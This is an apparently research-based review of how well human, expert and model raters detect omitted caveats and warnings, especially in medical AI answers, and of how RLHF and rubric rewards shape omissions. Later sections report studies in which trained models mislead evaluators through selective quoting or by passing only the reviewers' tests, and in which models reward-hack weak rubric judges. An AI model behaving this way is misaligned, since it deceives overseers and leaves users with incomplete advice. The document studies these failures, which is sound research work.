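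In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019), members of the public read nine short science stories, some of which ended with a caveat. On a 100-point scale, they judged the researchers to be about 14 points less confident when the story mentioned a need for more research, and 19 points less confident when it also gave a specific reason for caution.

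Average interest differed by less than half a point between stories with and without the caveats, and other participants found both versions about equally easy to understand (81 and 82 points). This is evidence against the idea that people generally dislike caveats. It also means that deleting a caveat made the researchers seem surer than they were without making the story less interesting or harder to understand. But interest is not the same as quality, and nobody asked the participants whether anything was missing.

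A second experiment suggests that readers may respond to the label "caveat" more than to the content of the caveat. Bott and colleagues added a sentence about brain activity to a story, and the sentence placed no limit on the finding. When they introduced it as a caveat, participants rated the researchers about 6 points less confident than in the story without it. When they introduced the same material as an exciting development, confidence did not fall. A rater might similarly give an answer credit for caution because it contains "one caution: take ibuprofen with food", even though the warning about warfarin is missing.

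If readers make up for a missing caveat themselves, they should end up with similar beliefs whether or not the text contains it. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested something close to this with 900 participants, nearly all patients or caregivers. Half read a published news story that exaggerated a treatment's benefits. The others read a version that the researchers had rewritten, with cautions such as a reminder that fewer than 1 percent of drugs tested on animals reach patients.

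Participants then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Those who read the original stories gave ratings 1.7 points higher for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 points higher for early trials without random assignment and 2.3 points higher for later randomised trials. They evidently did not fully correct for what the stories left out or exaggerated. However, the difference can't be attributed to the missing cautions alone, because the researchers also rewrote every headline and removed enthusiastic wording from nearly all the stories.

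This kind of slant can sway specialists too. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* describes an earlier trial in which cancer researchers read abstracts with and without it. They rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial when the abstract was slanted, even though they also rated the trial as less rigorous. Some of them seem to have noticed a weakness but given it too little weight.

Journalists who work from a press release face a similar problem to raters, since they have to decide whether it lacks a warning that readers need. In *Claims of causality in health news*, when a press release included a statement about whether the study could show cause and effect, about 20 percent of news stories included one too. When the press release had no such statement, almost no stories had one, so journalists rarely added the caveat themselves. They may not have noticed that it was missing,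 or they may have decided that it wasn't worth the space. The press releases with and without such statements may also have differed in other ways.

Press officers have little reason to fear that caveats will put editors off. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* covers 428 press releases about studies that found a correlation. Only 14 percent warned against inferring causation. Of the releases with this warning, 63 percent led to news stories, compared with 47 percent of those without it.

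### Asking people about a caveat that isn't there

A small study offers a more direct hint that people overlook a missing disclaimer. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed each of 52 people about ten short texts of advice, varying whether and where a disclaimer appeared. After each text, participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 (no influence) to 5 (very strong influence).

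The average was 3.12 for texts without a disclaimer, hardly lower than the 3.23 to 3.40 for texts with one. Someone who noticed the lack of a disclaimer would presumably have chosen 1. But some participants may have meant that its absence influenced them, or may have been thinking of a disclaimer in an earlier text. The disclaimers were also boilerplate, so the absence of one is much less serious than the absence of a warning about a drug.

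Raters can disagree about whether an answer has an adequate caveat even when they know what to look for. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would point out that information was missing, ask for it, or qualify the advice. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

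One clinician found 52 percent of the replies suitably cautious, and the other found 70 percent. They disagreed about 13 replies (kappa = 0.47), and in 11 of these the more lenient clinician accepted a reply that the stricter one rejected. Either the lenient clinician missed the lack of a caveat in some replies, or the stricter one expected too much.

Some of the shortened messages still contained enough information for a proper answer, so a caveat may not have been necessary. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Afrasyab identified 28 replies to clinical questions for which relevant information really was missing. The clinicians accepted 46 and 68 percent of these, so the gap between them was no smaller.

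### Why one rater's list of caveats is likely to be partial

A rater has to think of a caveat to notice that it is missing. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) gives some idea of how much experts differ in the limitations they list. Seven specialists assessed 24 research papers on a virus that may cause breast cancer, with three assigned to each paper. Part of the assessment was to list the limitations of using the paper as evidence.

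The specialists mostly named different limitations. An AI model scored how much each pair of their written answers overlapped, and the scores for limitations were among the lowest of any question. The researchers also read the answers and found that the specialists had focused on different aspects of the paper without contradicting each other, so each had left out valid points that a colleague included. The AI models in the study sometimes raised important points that all three specialists had missed.

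A rough calculation shows what low overlap could mean. Suppose one expert names four limitations, a second also names four, and only one appears on both lists. The second expert has caught a quarter of the first expert's list. If the two worked independently and every limitation was equally easy to think of, the second expert has probably caught about a quarter of all the limitations, and there are about

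N = (4 × 4) / 1 = 16

in total. Three such experts together would name about 58 percent of them (1 − 0.75³). Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again.

The estimate would be too low if some limitations are so obvious that everyone names them. It would be too high if experts from different fields look for different problems, or if experts write down only the one or two points they consider most important, as they often did in this study. They might have recognised the others at once if shown a list.

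Some of a paper's limitations don't belong in a short answer about it. But if experts disagree about which limitations are most important, they will also expect different caveats. A rater who thinks of only a quarter of the caveats that experts would jointly ask for can notice at most a quarter of the missing ones.

*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* reports a similar pattern. Three physicians in the relevant specialty assessed each of 100 medical answers. For 16 answers, at least one of the three saw potential harm, but for 15 of these the other two did not. Patients rated the 16 answers as no less useful than the rest. The harm could have come from false statements as well as missing caveats, so this is only indirect evidence about omissions.

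Two raters who give an answer the same score may have noticed different gaps, or none. In the study of cancer papers, at least two of the three specialists gave the same score on 80 percent of the rating-scale questions, which included the strength of the evidence, but the limitations they listed overlapped little.

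## Do expert raters miss less?

A pharmacist who rates the ibuprofen answer has an advantage over a crowdworker, because the word "warfarin" will probably make the pharmacist think of bleeding. Training gives a rater a longer mental list of things that might be missing. But an expert who knows the warning by heart may also fill it in while reading and not notice that the answer left it out. The clinicians in the Yavchitz study may have done something similar, assuming a review's weaknesses without reading about them.

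To measure experts' advantage, a researcher would give experts and crowdworkers the same answers with planted omissions. Most researchers have tested only experts. Their results show how much experts miss, but are weak evidence on whether experts miss less than other people.

### Authors judging answers about their own papers

Few raters know a text as well as the person who wrote it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* reports a study of ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions, three about each paper and three that required all three papers. Mixtral 8x7B, a fairly small open model, answered using up to 60 sentences that a search program picked from the papers.

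In the first part of a two-hour session, the scientists read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them. In the second part, they went through a list of 34 questions about possible errors. The researchers had written the list from feedback that two other experts gave on 68 earlier answers.

All ten scientists complained about incomplete answers before they saw the list. Eight said an answer missed a paper's main point, and eight said answers lacked details. The table adds up the mentions for each broad class of error. A mention is one scientist reporting one type of error, however many times it occurred. The counts for the second part seem to include only scientists who hadn't already reported that type, since the two counts never total more than ten.

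| Class of error | Mentions without the list | Mentions added with the list | Share mentioned without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answer (6 types) | 36 | 2 | 95% |
| Incomplete answer (8 types) | 33 | 10 | 77% |
| Hallucination (4 types) | 4 | 10 | 29% |

The list helped mainly with hallucinations, especially invented or wrong citations. One scientist noticed these unprompted and eight more noticed them with the list, although the text of the paper names only five of the eight. The scientists also noticed, unprompted, three other types of hallucination that the list didn't cover, and mentioned them eight times in all.

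These results count against a simple claim that experts overlook omissions. The scientists thought of completeness without needing the list, so they weren't attending only to the statements in front of them. The type of error they most often overlooked was present on the page, and anyone could have checked it.

The list did bring out some omissions, though. Six of the ten added mentions concerned an entire paper the answer had ignored, missing references, or gaps in a timeline. Without the list, the scientists mentioned these three types only three times in total. So they readily noticed when an answer left out the point of their paper, but were less likely to notice omissions at the edge of the question.

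None of this gives a detection rate, because nobody established how many omissions the answers contained. A scientist who overlooks most omissions will still mention incompleteness if the answers contain enough of them. Suppose the twelve answers contained 20 omissions and each scientist had a one-in-five chance of noticing each one. The chance that a given scientist noticed at least one would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent, and the chance that all ten did would be about 89 percent. Newer models probably leave out less than Mixtral did, which would make the remaining omissions harder to find.

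### What authorship adds

A paper's author knows what it contains and which parts matter. In the earlier round, an expert asked how a team had tested an array of microphones before using it. The answer included a place, a year and the fact that 8 of the 185 microphones had needed replacing. The expert called it accurate but incomplete because it omitted the main test, from which the team had learned most of what it needed to improve the array. A physicist from another field could have thought the same answer thorough.

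The scientists had also written the questions, so they had some idea of what each answer should contain before they read it, which is close to having a checklist. One scientist asked how a certain kind of lens element is made and got a more or less true description of its properties and uses. Another asked for experimental results and got the design goals. Someone who hadn't asked the question might have accepted either reply, since both were on the right subject.

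But an author's standard for completeness may differ from a reader's. Some of the scientists wanted full technical detail, while others found the same amount of detail wordy. The study included no answers known to be complete, so it can't show how often authors call an answer incomplete when it has everything an ordinary reader needs.

Being authors also didn't help the scientists catch errors they never thought to look for. Only one of the ten set out to check the citations, and another noticed an error because it was in their own name. The researchers suspect that the others didn't know models invent citations, or didn't have time to look them up.

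### Planted errors in messages and radiology reports

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting the errors themselves. Fox and colleagues collected the published results for human reviewers in August 2026. In one study, by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and a similar share of the objective errors.

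The physicians missed at least two thirds of the omissions, but they missed about as many of the false statements. Fox and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry between the two that they found in AI reviewers appears to be characteristic of machines, not of reviewing in general. In *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) apply the search argument to clinicians and suggest that omissions may be especially hard for them to identify, but the patient-message result doesn't support this.

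The two rates could be similar because physicians who check a draft from memory also miss believable false statements, which is the flaw in the search argument. Or the physicians may have skimmed. If they read 35 percent of the drafts carefully, caught 90 percent of the false statements and 75 percent of the omissions in those, and caught nothing in the rest, their overall detection rates would be about 32 and 26 percent, both between a quarter and a third. Careful readers would then miss omissions more often than false statements, but the overall rates would hardly show it. The range is also wide enough that physicians could have done slightly better on omissions.

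Radiologists did better on an easier task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 100 Chinese hospital reports, planted 64 errors of five types in half of them, and had twelve radiologists look for the errors. Four were senior radiologists, four were less senior attending radiologists, and four were residents, who are still in training. According to Fox and colleagues, the twelve caught between 42 and 92 percent of the omissions, averaging 61.8 percent.

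These omissions differ from a missing drug warning. Some were single missing words, such as the "no" in "no fracture", which leaves a false statement and so is a commission error. In others, the conclusion left out a problem that the report had described. For example, one report mentioned fluid in the sinuses but concluded that the scan was normal. A reader can catch that kind of omission by comparing the conclusion with the rest of the report.

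The study's abstract gives lower figures for two residents, who found 25 and 50 percent of "critical omissions". The 25 percent figure is below the minimum that Fox and colleagues quote, perhaps because their figure covers a different set of omissions. Two residents also found only 33 percent each of a mixed group of errors that included wrong dates and wrong units, so omissions weren't clearly the hardest type. The 64 errors were of five types, an average of about 13 per type, so finding one more or one fewer would change a radiologist's rate for that type by about 8 percentage points.

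Other tests of clinicians had very different results. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes one by Gertz and colleagues, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3 percent of planted errors of all types, including omissions, and less senior ones caught 80.0 percent. Shen and colleagues cite another in which radiologists found only 33 to 69 percent of factual errors in reports on head scans. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained false statements, and were right 81 and 69 percent of the time.

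Results therefore differ much more between tests than between omissions and false statements within a test. The tests used different material, errors of different sizes and different instructions for reviewers, so comparing the omission rate from one study with the error rate from another would reveal little about whether experts miss one more often than the other. Only the patient-message study and the radiology tests had the same experts look for both, and they provide weak evidence of a difference.

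### Errors planned and errors logged

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger dataset of planted errors. A language model wrote three versions of each of 100 reports on chest and abdominal scans. It planted up to seven errors in each version, 1,072 in all, following a plan that covered nine types of error. Two of four radiologists then read each version beside the original report and logged every error they found, without knowing what the model had planted.

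The radiologists logged 1,582 errors in 600 readings. If each logged error corresponds to one planted error, they found about 74 percent of what they could have found (1,582 of 2 × 1,072). They seldom raised false alarms, logging three errors in 32 readings of versions without planted errors.

Hallucinated findings made up 57 percent of the logged errors, and omissions made up only 9 percent. These shares alone don't show that the radiologists missed omissions more often, because detection rates also depend on how many errors of each type the model planted. If the nine types had been equally common, there would have been about 119 errors of each type, or 238 chances to log one. The roughly 142 logged omissions would then be 60 percent of the possible total, but the radiologists would also have logged about 900 hallucinated findings out of a possible 238. So either the model planted far more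 hallucinated findings than omissions, or the radiologists logged other types of error as hallucinated findings.

The plan was uneven. When the original report was normal, it had no abnormal finding to leave out, so the model only added findings. The 9 percent is therefore not evidence that the radiologists overlooked omissions. Matching each planted error to the log would give a detection rate for each type, and would be one of the better tests of whether experts miss omissions more often than other errors.

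Agreement between the radiologists is a little more informative. Corbière and colleagues measured how similarly the two radiologists ranked the versions by number of errors, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement was 0.82 for hallucinated findings, 0.66 for missed findings, 0.66 for wrong locations, 0.59 for statements with the wrong degree of certainty, and 0.58 for wrong severity. The radiologists were thus less consistent about omissions than about hallucinations, but at least as consistent as they were about the other three kinds of error, which are visible on the page. They also had the original report beside them, which made omissions easier to find.

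The same log provides some evidence about low weighting. The researchers had planned every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged only 29 percent of the errors they logged to be significant. The share was also 29 percent for hallucinations alone, so it must have been about the same for all the other types together. The radiologists therefore discounted most of the errors they saw, whether or not these were omissions. This may have been sound judgement, since many of the invented findings were harmless.

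The radiologists also agreed less about which errors were significant (0.40) than about the number of errors (0.69). The experts in Wadhwa et al. and Xu et al. likewise differed in how much weight they gave to missing information.

### Rating answers for missing risks

Radiologists who compare two reports have a complete text to work from, but a physician who rates an answer to a patient's question usually has only the question, the answer and their training. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such ratings become more reliable when physicians judge one sentence at a time.

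Researchers took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had one answer from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of patient care rated the answers for correctness, relevance and whether they communicated risks, with three raters per answer. They judged some answers as a whole and others by up to six sampled sentences, and the researchers randomized the order.

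The researchers calculated agreement on the sentence ratings in two ways. They compared the ratings of individual sentences, and they compared pass or fail results for whole answers, derived from those ratings. An answer passed on correctness if no sentence was wrong, and on relevance or risks if at least one sentence met that criterion. The table shows agreement measured with a version of kappa.

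| What the physicians rated | Whole answer | Individual sentences | Sentences combined into pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

When raters judged answers sentence by sentence, they agreed more on correctness and less on relevance, and their agreement on risks stayed low. Bologna and colleagues think agreement on risks was low because raters have to work out what the answer should have said, which is no easier when judging by sentence. Also, under the pass-or-fail rule, an answer passes if it mentions any risk, so one that warned about upset stomachs would pass even if it didn't mention bleeding.

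However, the figures overstate the difference in agreement between correctness and risks. This version of kappa assumes that raters choosing at random would use every label equally often. If nearly all the answers are correct, raters will agree most of the time whether or not they are careful. Two physicians who marked 97 percent of answers as correct without reading them would agree about 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.88. Correctness scores in the sentence ratings ranged from 0.93 to 0.99 out of 1, so most of the agreement on correctness could have arisen this way.

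For risks, the sentence scores were around 0.3. Two physicians who each passed a random 30 percent of answers would have a kappa of 0.16, compared with the 0.27 in the table. So agreement was low partly because answers varied in whether they mentioned risks but hardly varied in whether they were correct. The low agreement isn't good evidence that physicians judge missing warnings less reliably than false statements.

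Physicians seem to notice missing risks when the form asks about them. On the whole-answer form, Llama's answers scored 0.38 for communicating risks, GPT-4's 0.20 and the physicians' own 0.03. The two models scored between 0.91 and 0.94 for correctness and relevance, so physicians evidently can rate an answer as correct and relevant and still mark it down for leaving out risks. Some of the low scores may be too harsh, because the researchers had no list of the risks each answer needed to mention.

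Physician raters also seem to be affected by length. The physician-written answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens compared with 170 for Llama's. They scored 0.78 for correctness when raters judged whole answers and 0.99 when raters judged individual sentences. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters saw longer answers as more informative and that this influenced their judgments of accuracy, which would fit the ratings by Wu and Aji's graduates.

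### How often anyone asks experts about completeness

If experts notice more when a form names the quality, the number of forms that name it matters. In *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Yang, Ko and Woo (2026) reviewed 71 studies that had appeared by July 2025 and in which people rated language models' answers on health. Seventy of the studies tested ChatGPT. In 51, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty, and panels usually had five members or fewer.

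Raters judged accuracy in 56 of the studies and completeness in 37. In the 34 studies without a completeness rating, an omission could affect the results only if it lowered another rating, such as usefulness or safety. These studies can't show whether the experts noticed omissions.

Even when the rating form included completeness, studies didn't all define it the same way. In 23 studies the raters judged whether the answer covered the essential points, in 13 whether it gave enough information, and in 6 whether it went into detail. Some studies used more than one of these definitions. An answer can be detailed and still lack an essential point, as the longer ibuprofen answer did. Two studies used only a checklist, and a few more may have combined one with a rating scale.

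Missing caveats received even less attention. Only one of the 71 studies had raters judge whether an answer gave suitable warnings, and none of those raters were clinicians. In eighteen studies, raters assessed safety in some form, mostly by judging whether the answer could cause harm. A physician could do that by looking for dangerous advice and never consider whether a warning was missing.

Yang and colleagues counted what researchers asked expert raters, but didn't measure how well the raters answered. Their figures still mean that a high expert rating in this literature is often no evidence that an answer is complete, so readers first have to check whether the researchers asked the experts about omissions.

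### What helps an expert

Knowledge of the subject probably helps. In Shen and colleagues' study, two residents found 51.6 and 53.1 percent of all planted errors, while more senior radiologists found between 68.8 and 93.8 percent. Senior radiologists also found more errors than junior ones in Gertz and colleagues' test, but the difference was smaller. Both studies counted errors of every type, so these results don't show that experience helps with omissions in particular. Even the residents had far more training than a crowdworker, so the gap between experts and untrained raters could be larger.

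Having the source should help experts find omissions, as it helps other raters. Clinicians in a study called CARE had the source and still found only 50.4 percent of omissions, compared with a quarter to a third for the physicians who reviewed patient messages. These were different people doing different tasks, so the source may not explain the difference.

The effect of time is less clear. Bologna and colleagues' physicians took about four minutes per answer when they judged it as a whole and nearly eight when they judged it sentence by sentence. The extra time didn't make them more confident, and their agreement about risks rose clearly on only one of the two calculations. The NASA scientists found more during the second part of their session, but they had both more time and a list of questions, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two. Some scientists found the list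 tiring, which may have limited what they found with it.

Experts may also check more carefully when they are responsible for the result. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of notes made by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. But a clinician who signs a note, and so is responsible for it, has usually seen the patient and knows what was said. Speech recognition errors also include misheard and added words, not only dropped ones.

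Responsibility alone may not be enough to make expert raters catch errors. Physicians are normally responsible for the messages they send, yet those in the patient-message study missed most of the planted errors. Because the errors were planted, the physicians may have known that no real patient depended on the reply. Researchers could test whether accountability helps by giving physicians the same drafts, telling half of them that a colleague will check their work, and comparing how many planted omissions and false statements each half finds.

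## What does training on these ratings do to a model's omissions?

If raters overlook a missing warning, training on their ratings does little to make the model include it. If the warning also makes the answer less pleasant to read, training may teach the model to leave it out. But raters tend to prefer longer answers, which usually omit less, so training could also reduce omissions. Only experiments can show which effect is larger in practice, though arithmetic can show when each would be.

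### When leaving out a caveat scores higher

As a hypothetical example, suppose a share d of raters notice that the warfarin warning is missing, and each of them takes w points off the rating. Leaving out the warning then lowers the average rating by d × w points. Suppose also that every rater takes off c points when the warning is included, because it makes the answer longer and less reassuring. The answer without the warning gets the higher average rating whenever d × w is less than c.

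With w = 10, d = 0.25 and c = 3, an answer loses 2.5 points for leaving out the warning and 3 for including it, so the worse answer scores half a point higher. If half the raters notice the omission, the answer without the warning loses 5 points, and the answer with it scores 2 points higher. Including the warning gives the higher score once d exceeds c/w, which is 0.3 here.

The penalty c for including a warning could be much smaller than 3. Readers in the Bott study found science stories with caveats about as easy to understand as those without, and if c is zero, training favours the warning if any rater notices that it is missing. But more assertive texts got higher scores in the Hosking study, so a warning might lower an answer's score by making it sound less sure.

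For pairwise comparisons, the difference in points goes into the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(without over with) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d·w)).

P is the probability that a rater prefers the answer without the warning, e is about 2.718, and c − d·w is that answer's lead, counting one rating point as one unit of reward. A lead of 0.5 gives a probability of 62 percent, and a lead of −2 gives 12 percent.

This calculation treats every rater as the average rater, but raters differ in whether they notice the omission. Those who miss it prefer the answer with the omission about 95 percent of the time, because it reads better, while those who notice it almost never do. The last column of the table accounts for this difference.

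| Share of raters who notice | Average cost of leaving the warning out | Cost of including it | Prefer the answer without it, if all raters were average | Prefer the answer without it, if each rater notices or doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 62% | 71% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 27% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 12% | 48% |

With individual raters, the answer without the warning wins until nearly half of them notice the omission. A vote records which answer a rater preferred but not by how much, so a majority who find the answer without the warning easier to read can outvote a minority who think the omission is dangerous.

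In practice, d may be higher in a pairwise comparison like this one, because the rater sees the warning in the other answer.

Training can turn a small difference in reward into a strong tendency. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the usual training objective as the reward minus λ times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. At the optimum of that objective, if one answer's reward is higher than another's by Δr, the odds of producing it rather than the other are multiplied by e^(Δr/λ). With their λ of 0.04, a difference of only 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12. If the answer without the warning has that advantage, a model that initially included the warning half the time would include it about 8 percent of the time. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and the same effect would make the warning more common if the answer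 containing it had the higher reward.

### What a preference for length adds

If raters like length, any extra sentence can raise the reward, whether it is the warfarin warning or a remark about heat packs. Training then favours the additions whose absence would lower the average rating most. Suppose 90 percent of raters notice when an answer lacks advice to see a doctor, and take off 4 points. That omission lowers the average rating by 3.6 points, compared with 2.5 for the missing warfarin warning, even though raters who notice the missing warning consider it far more serious. Training might therefore teach the model to add generic advice while still omitting specific warnings.

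Singhal and colleagues tested how much of RLHF's effect comes from longer answers, using LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. They trained it on three sets of preferences: human choices between WebGPT answers, votes on Stack Exchange, and synthetic pairs in which a model wrote one answer to be worse. To separate length from other improvements, they grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

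They also trained models with a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Language models standing in for human raters compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's.

| Preference data | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Share of the reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the usual reward | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
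| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Synthetic pairs | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the usual one on all three datasets, but the extra words may have added content. The length-only model trained for WebGPT questions averaged 118 tokens per answer. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but those answers won only 48 percent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that training for length while staying close to the starting model made the answers more descriptive. They didn't check whether the answers covered more of what the question needed.

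The reward model may contribute more to a model's omissions than the raters do. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Balancing the training pairs by length reduced the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. It had apparently learned little from the ratings apart from length, so it is unlikely to have learned to reward a particular warning.

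Rewarding accurate content instead of length has a similar weakness. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward based on how many of an answer's claims are supported. Adding true claims that don't address the question raises this reward. For every method that gave long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such filler.

### Training that makes faults harder to notice

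The illustration assumes that d stays the same during training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that people judged a model's answers less accurately after the model was trained with RLHF. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For each task, people judged 250 outputs from before RLHF and 250 from after, with three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program.

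Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table also shows how often people approved wrong outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
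| Reading, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

These figures cover wrong answers, so they don't directly measure omissions. But some of the methods the researchers describe involve leaving things out. The reading model sometimes supported a wrong answer by quoting only the parts of the passage that seemed to favour it.

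The programming task is a closer parallel to missing caveats, because a reviewer has to think of an unusual case to notice that a program doesn't handle it. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the human evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3 percent of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

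Wen and colleagues also trained the model on the same task with a reward for passing all the tests, about 34 per problem, which could detect more faults. The model's programs were then correct more often, and people's approval of wrong programs rose much less. This matches the illustration's prediction, though for code and with automatic tests in place of raters.

### Do reward models respond to missing content?

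*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite answers to produce pairs that differed mainly in one quality, such as vagueness or length, then scored the pairs with four reward models trained on a popular preference dataset.

The vagueness test used 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology. The vague answers mentioned many aspects of the subject without giving detail, while the specific ones went deeper into the most relevant aspect. The reward models scored the vague answer higher about 61 percent of the time, much more often than people preferred it, and their choice differed from that of the majority of human judges on more than half the pairs. The questions required expertise, so three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, and they knew what the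 study was about.

The reward models may have scored vague answers higher because they didn't penalize the omission of specifics. But the specific answers mentioned fewer aspects, so they had gaps too, and a reward model that rewarded breadth would also score the vague answers higher. The result is consistent with the idea that training fills generic gaps more readily than specific ones, but doesn't prove it.

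The length test is easier to interpret. GPT-4o lengthened the answers under instructions to change nothing else. Crowdworkers preferred the longer version only 33.7 percent of the time, while reward models scored it higher 60.1 percent of the time. The crowdworkers evidently disliked padding, so raters' usual preference for longer answers may owe a good deal to the extra content, whereas reward models learn to give higher scores for length itself.

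Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected much of this by adding 1,000 training pairs in which they had made the losing answer vaguer. The reward models' preference for vague answers then fell by about 30 percentage points (95 percent interval 17 to 43), and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. Developers could try the same with omissions, without relying on raters to notice them, by deleting a needed warning from a good answer and labelling the shortened copy as worse.

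Some evidence suggests that reward models respond to missing content. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes tests on models that score step-by-step reasoning. Removing the question generally changed the scores less than cutting parts of the solution, so the scores depended more on the solution being complete than on the question. However, a solution with missing steps is no longer coherent, whereas the ibuprofen answer reads smoothly without the warning. A reward model whose scores depend little on the question is also unlikely to detect that the warning is missing, since only the question mentions warfarin.

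### Training on checklists

Some developers have replaced overall ratings with checklists, usually called rubrics. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to evaluate another model's output, marks each item, and the weighted total is the reward. In its instructions for writing rubrics, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) defines essential items as critical facts or safety checks whose omission invalidates the answer. In terms of the illustration, a checklist can raise both the share of omissions detected and the penalty for each one. Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers mark missing information separately from other errors. They support detailed feedback because people find it hard to compare the overall quality of answers that contain several kinds of flaw.

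A checklist helps only if the judge notices when a response omits an item. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) give the example of a patient who asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The checklist required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marked the item as satisfied.

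To see how often this happens, they took 1,000 answers and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to satisfy a particular item while leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit for 82.0 percent of the items and GPT-5.4-mini for 69.8 percent, so the two judges detected only 18 and 30 percent of the omissions. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the judges withdrew credit 7 and 5 percent of the time, a rough false-alarm rate. The detection rates may be somewhat too low, because the judges may have wrongly credited some answers that already lacked the required content before the deletion.

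Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how a weak judge affects the trained model. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B identically except for the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three stronger models then checked how the judges had marked the answers.

During training on medical questions, the share of newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with the weaker judge and stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the stronger one. About 70 percent of all the rejected credits were for omissions, meaning items that the answer met only in part or content that it never stated.

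The weaker judge, which missed more omissions, also produced a model that gave worse medical answers. On HealthBench, a separate test with checklists written by physicians, that model reached 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the stronger judge scored 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving. The difference is modest and comes from one training run with each judge.

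Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical model's answers more complete but worse in other ways. LLM judges that did not see the checklists compared the trained model with the starting model and scored both on 7-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These judges preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent of the prompts. In training, about 90 percent of the checklist weight was for including something, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted material.

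If developers had used the same judges' overall preferences as the reward, training would presumably have pushed the model back towards shorter answers that omitted more. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to what an answer should avoid, but didn't test this.

Fan and Yoon tried making the judge stricter. Their judge gives separate scores for whether an answer satisfies an item, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest of the three counts. A small language model also answers quiz questions using only the trained model's answer, so an omitted fact can lower the reward even if the judge misses it. On difficult medical conversations, the small model's quiz accuracy was 36.1 percent with these and other changes, compared with 32.9 percent after ordinary checklist training of the same 8-billion-parameter model. This suggests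 the answers contained slightly more of the needed information, though the quiz was also part of the training reward.

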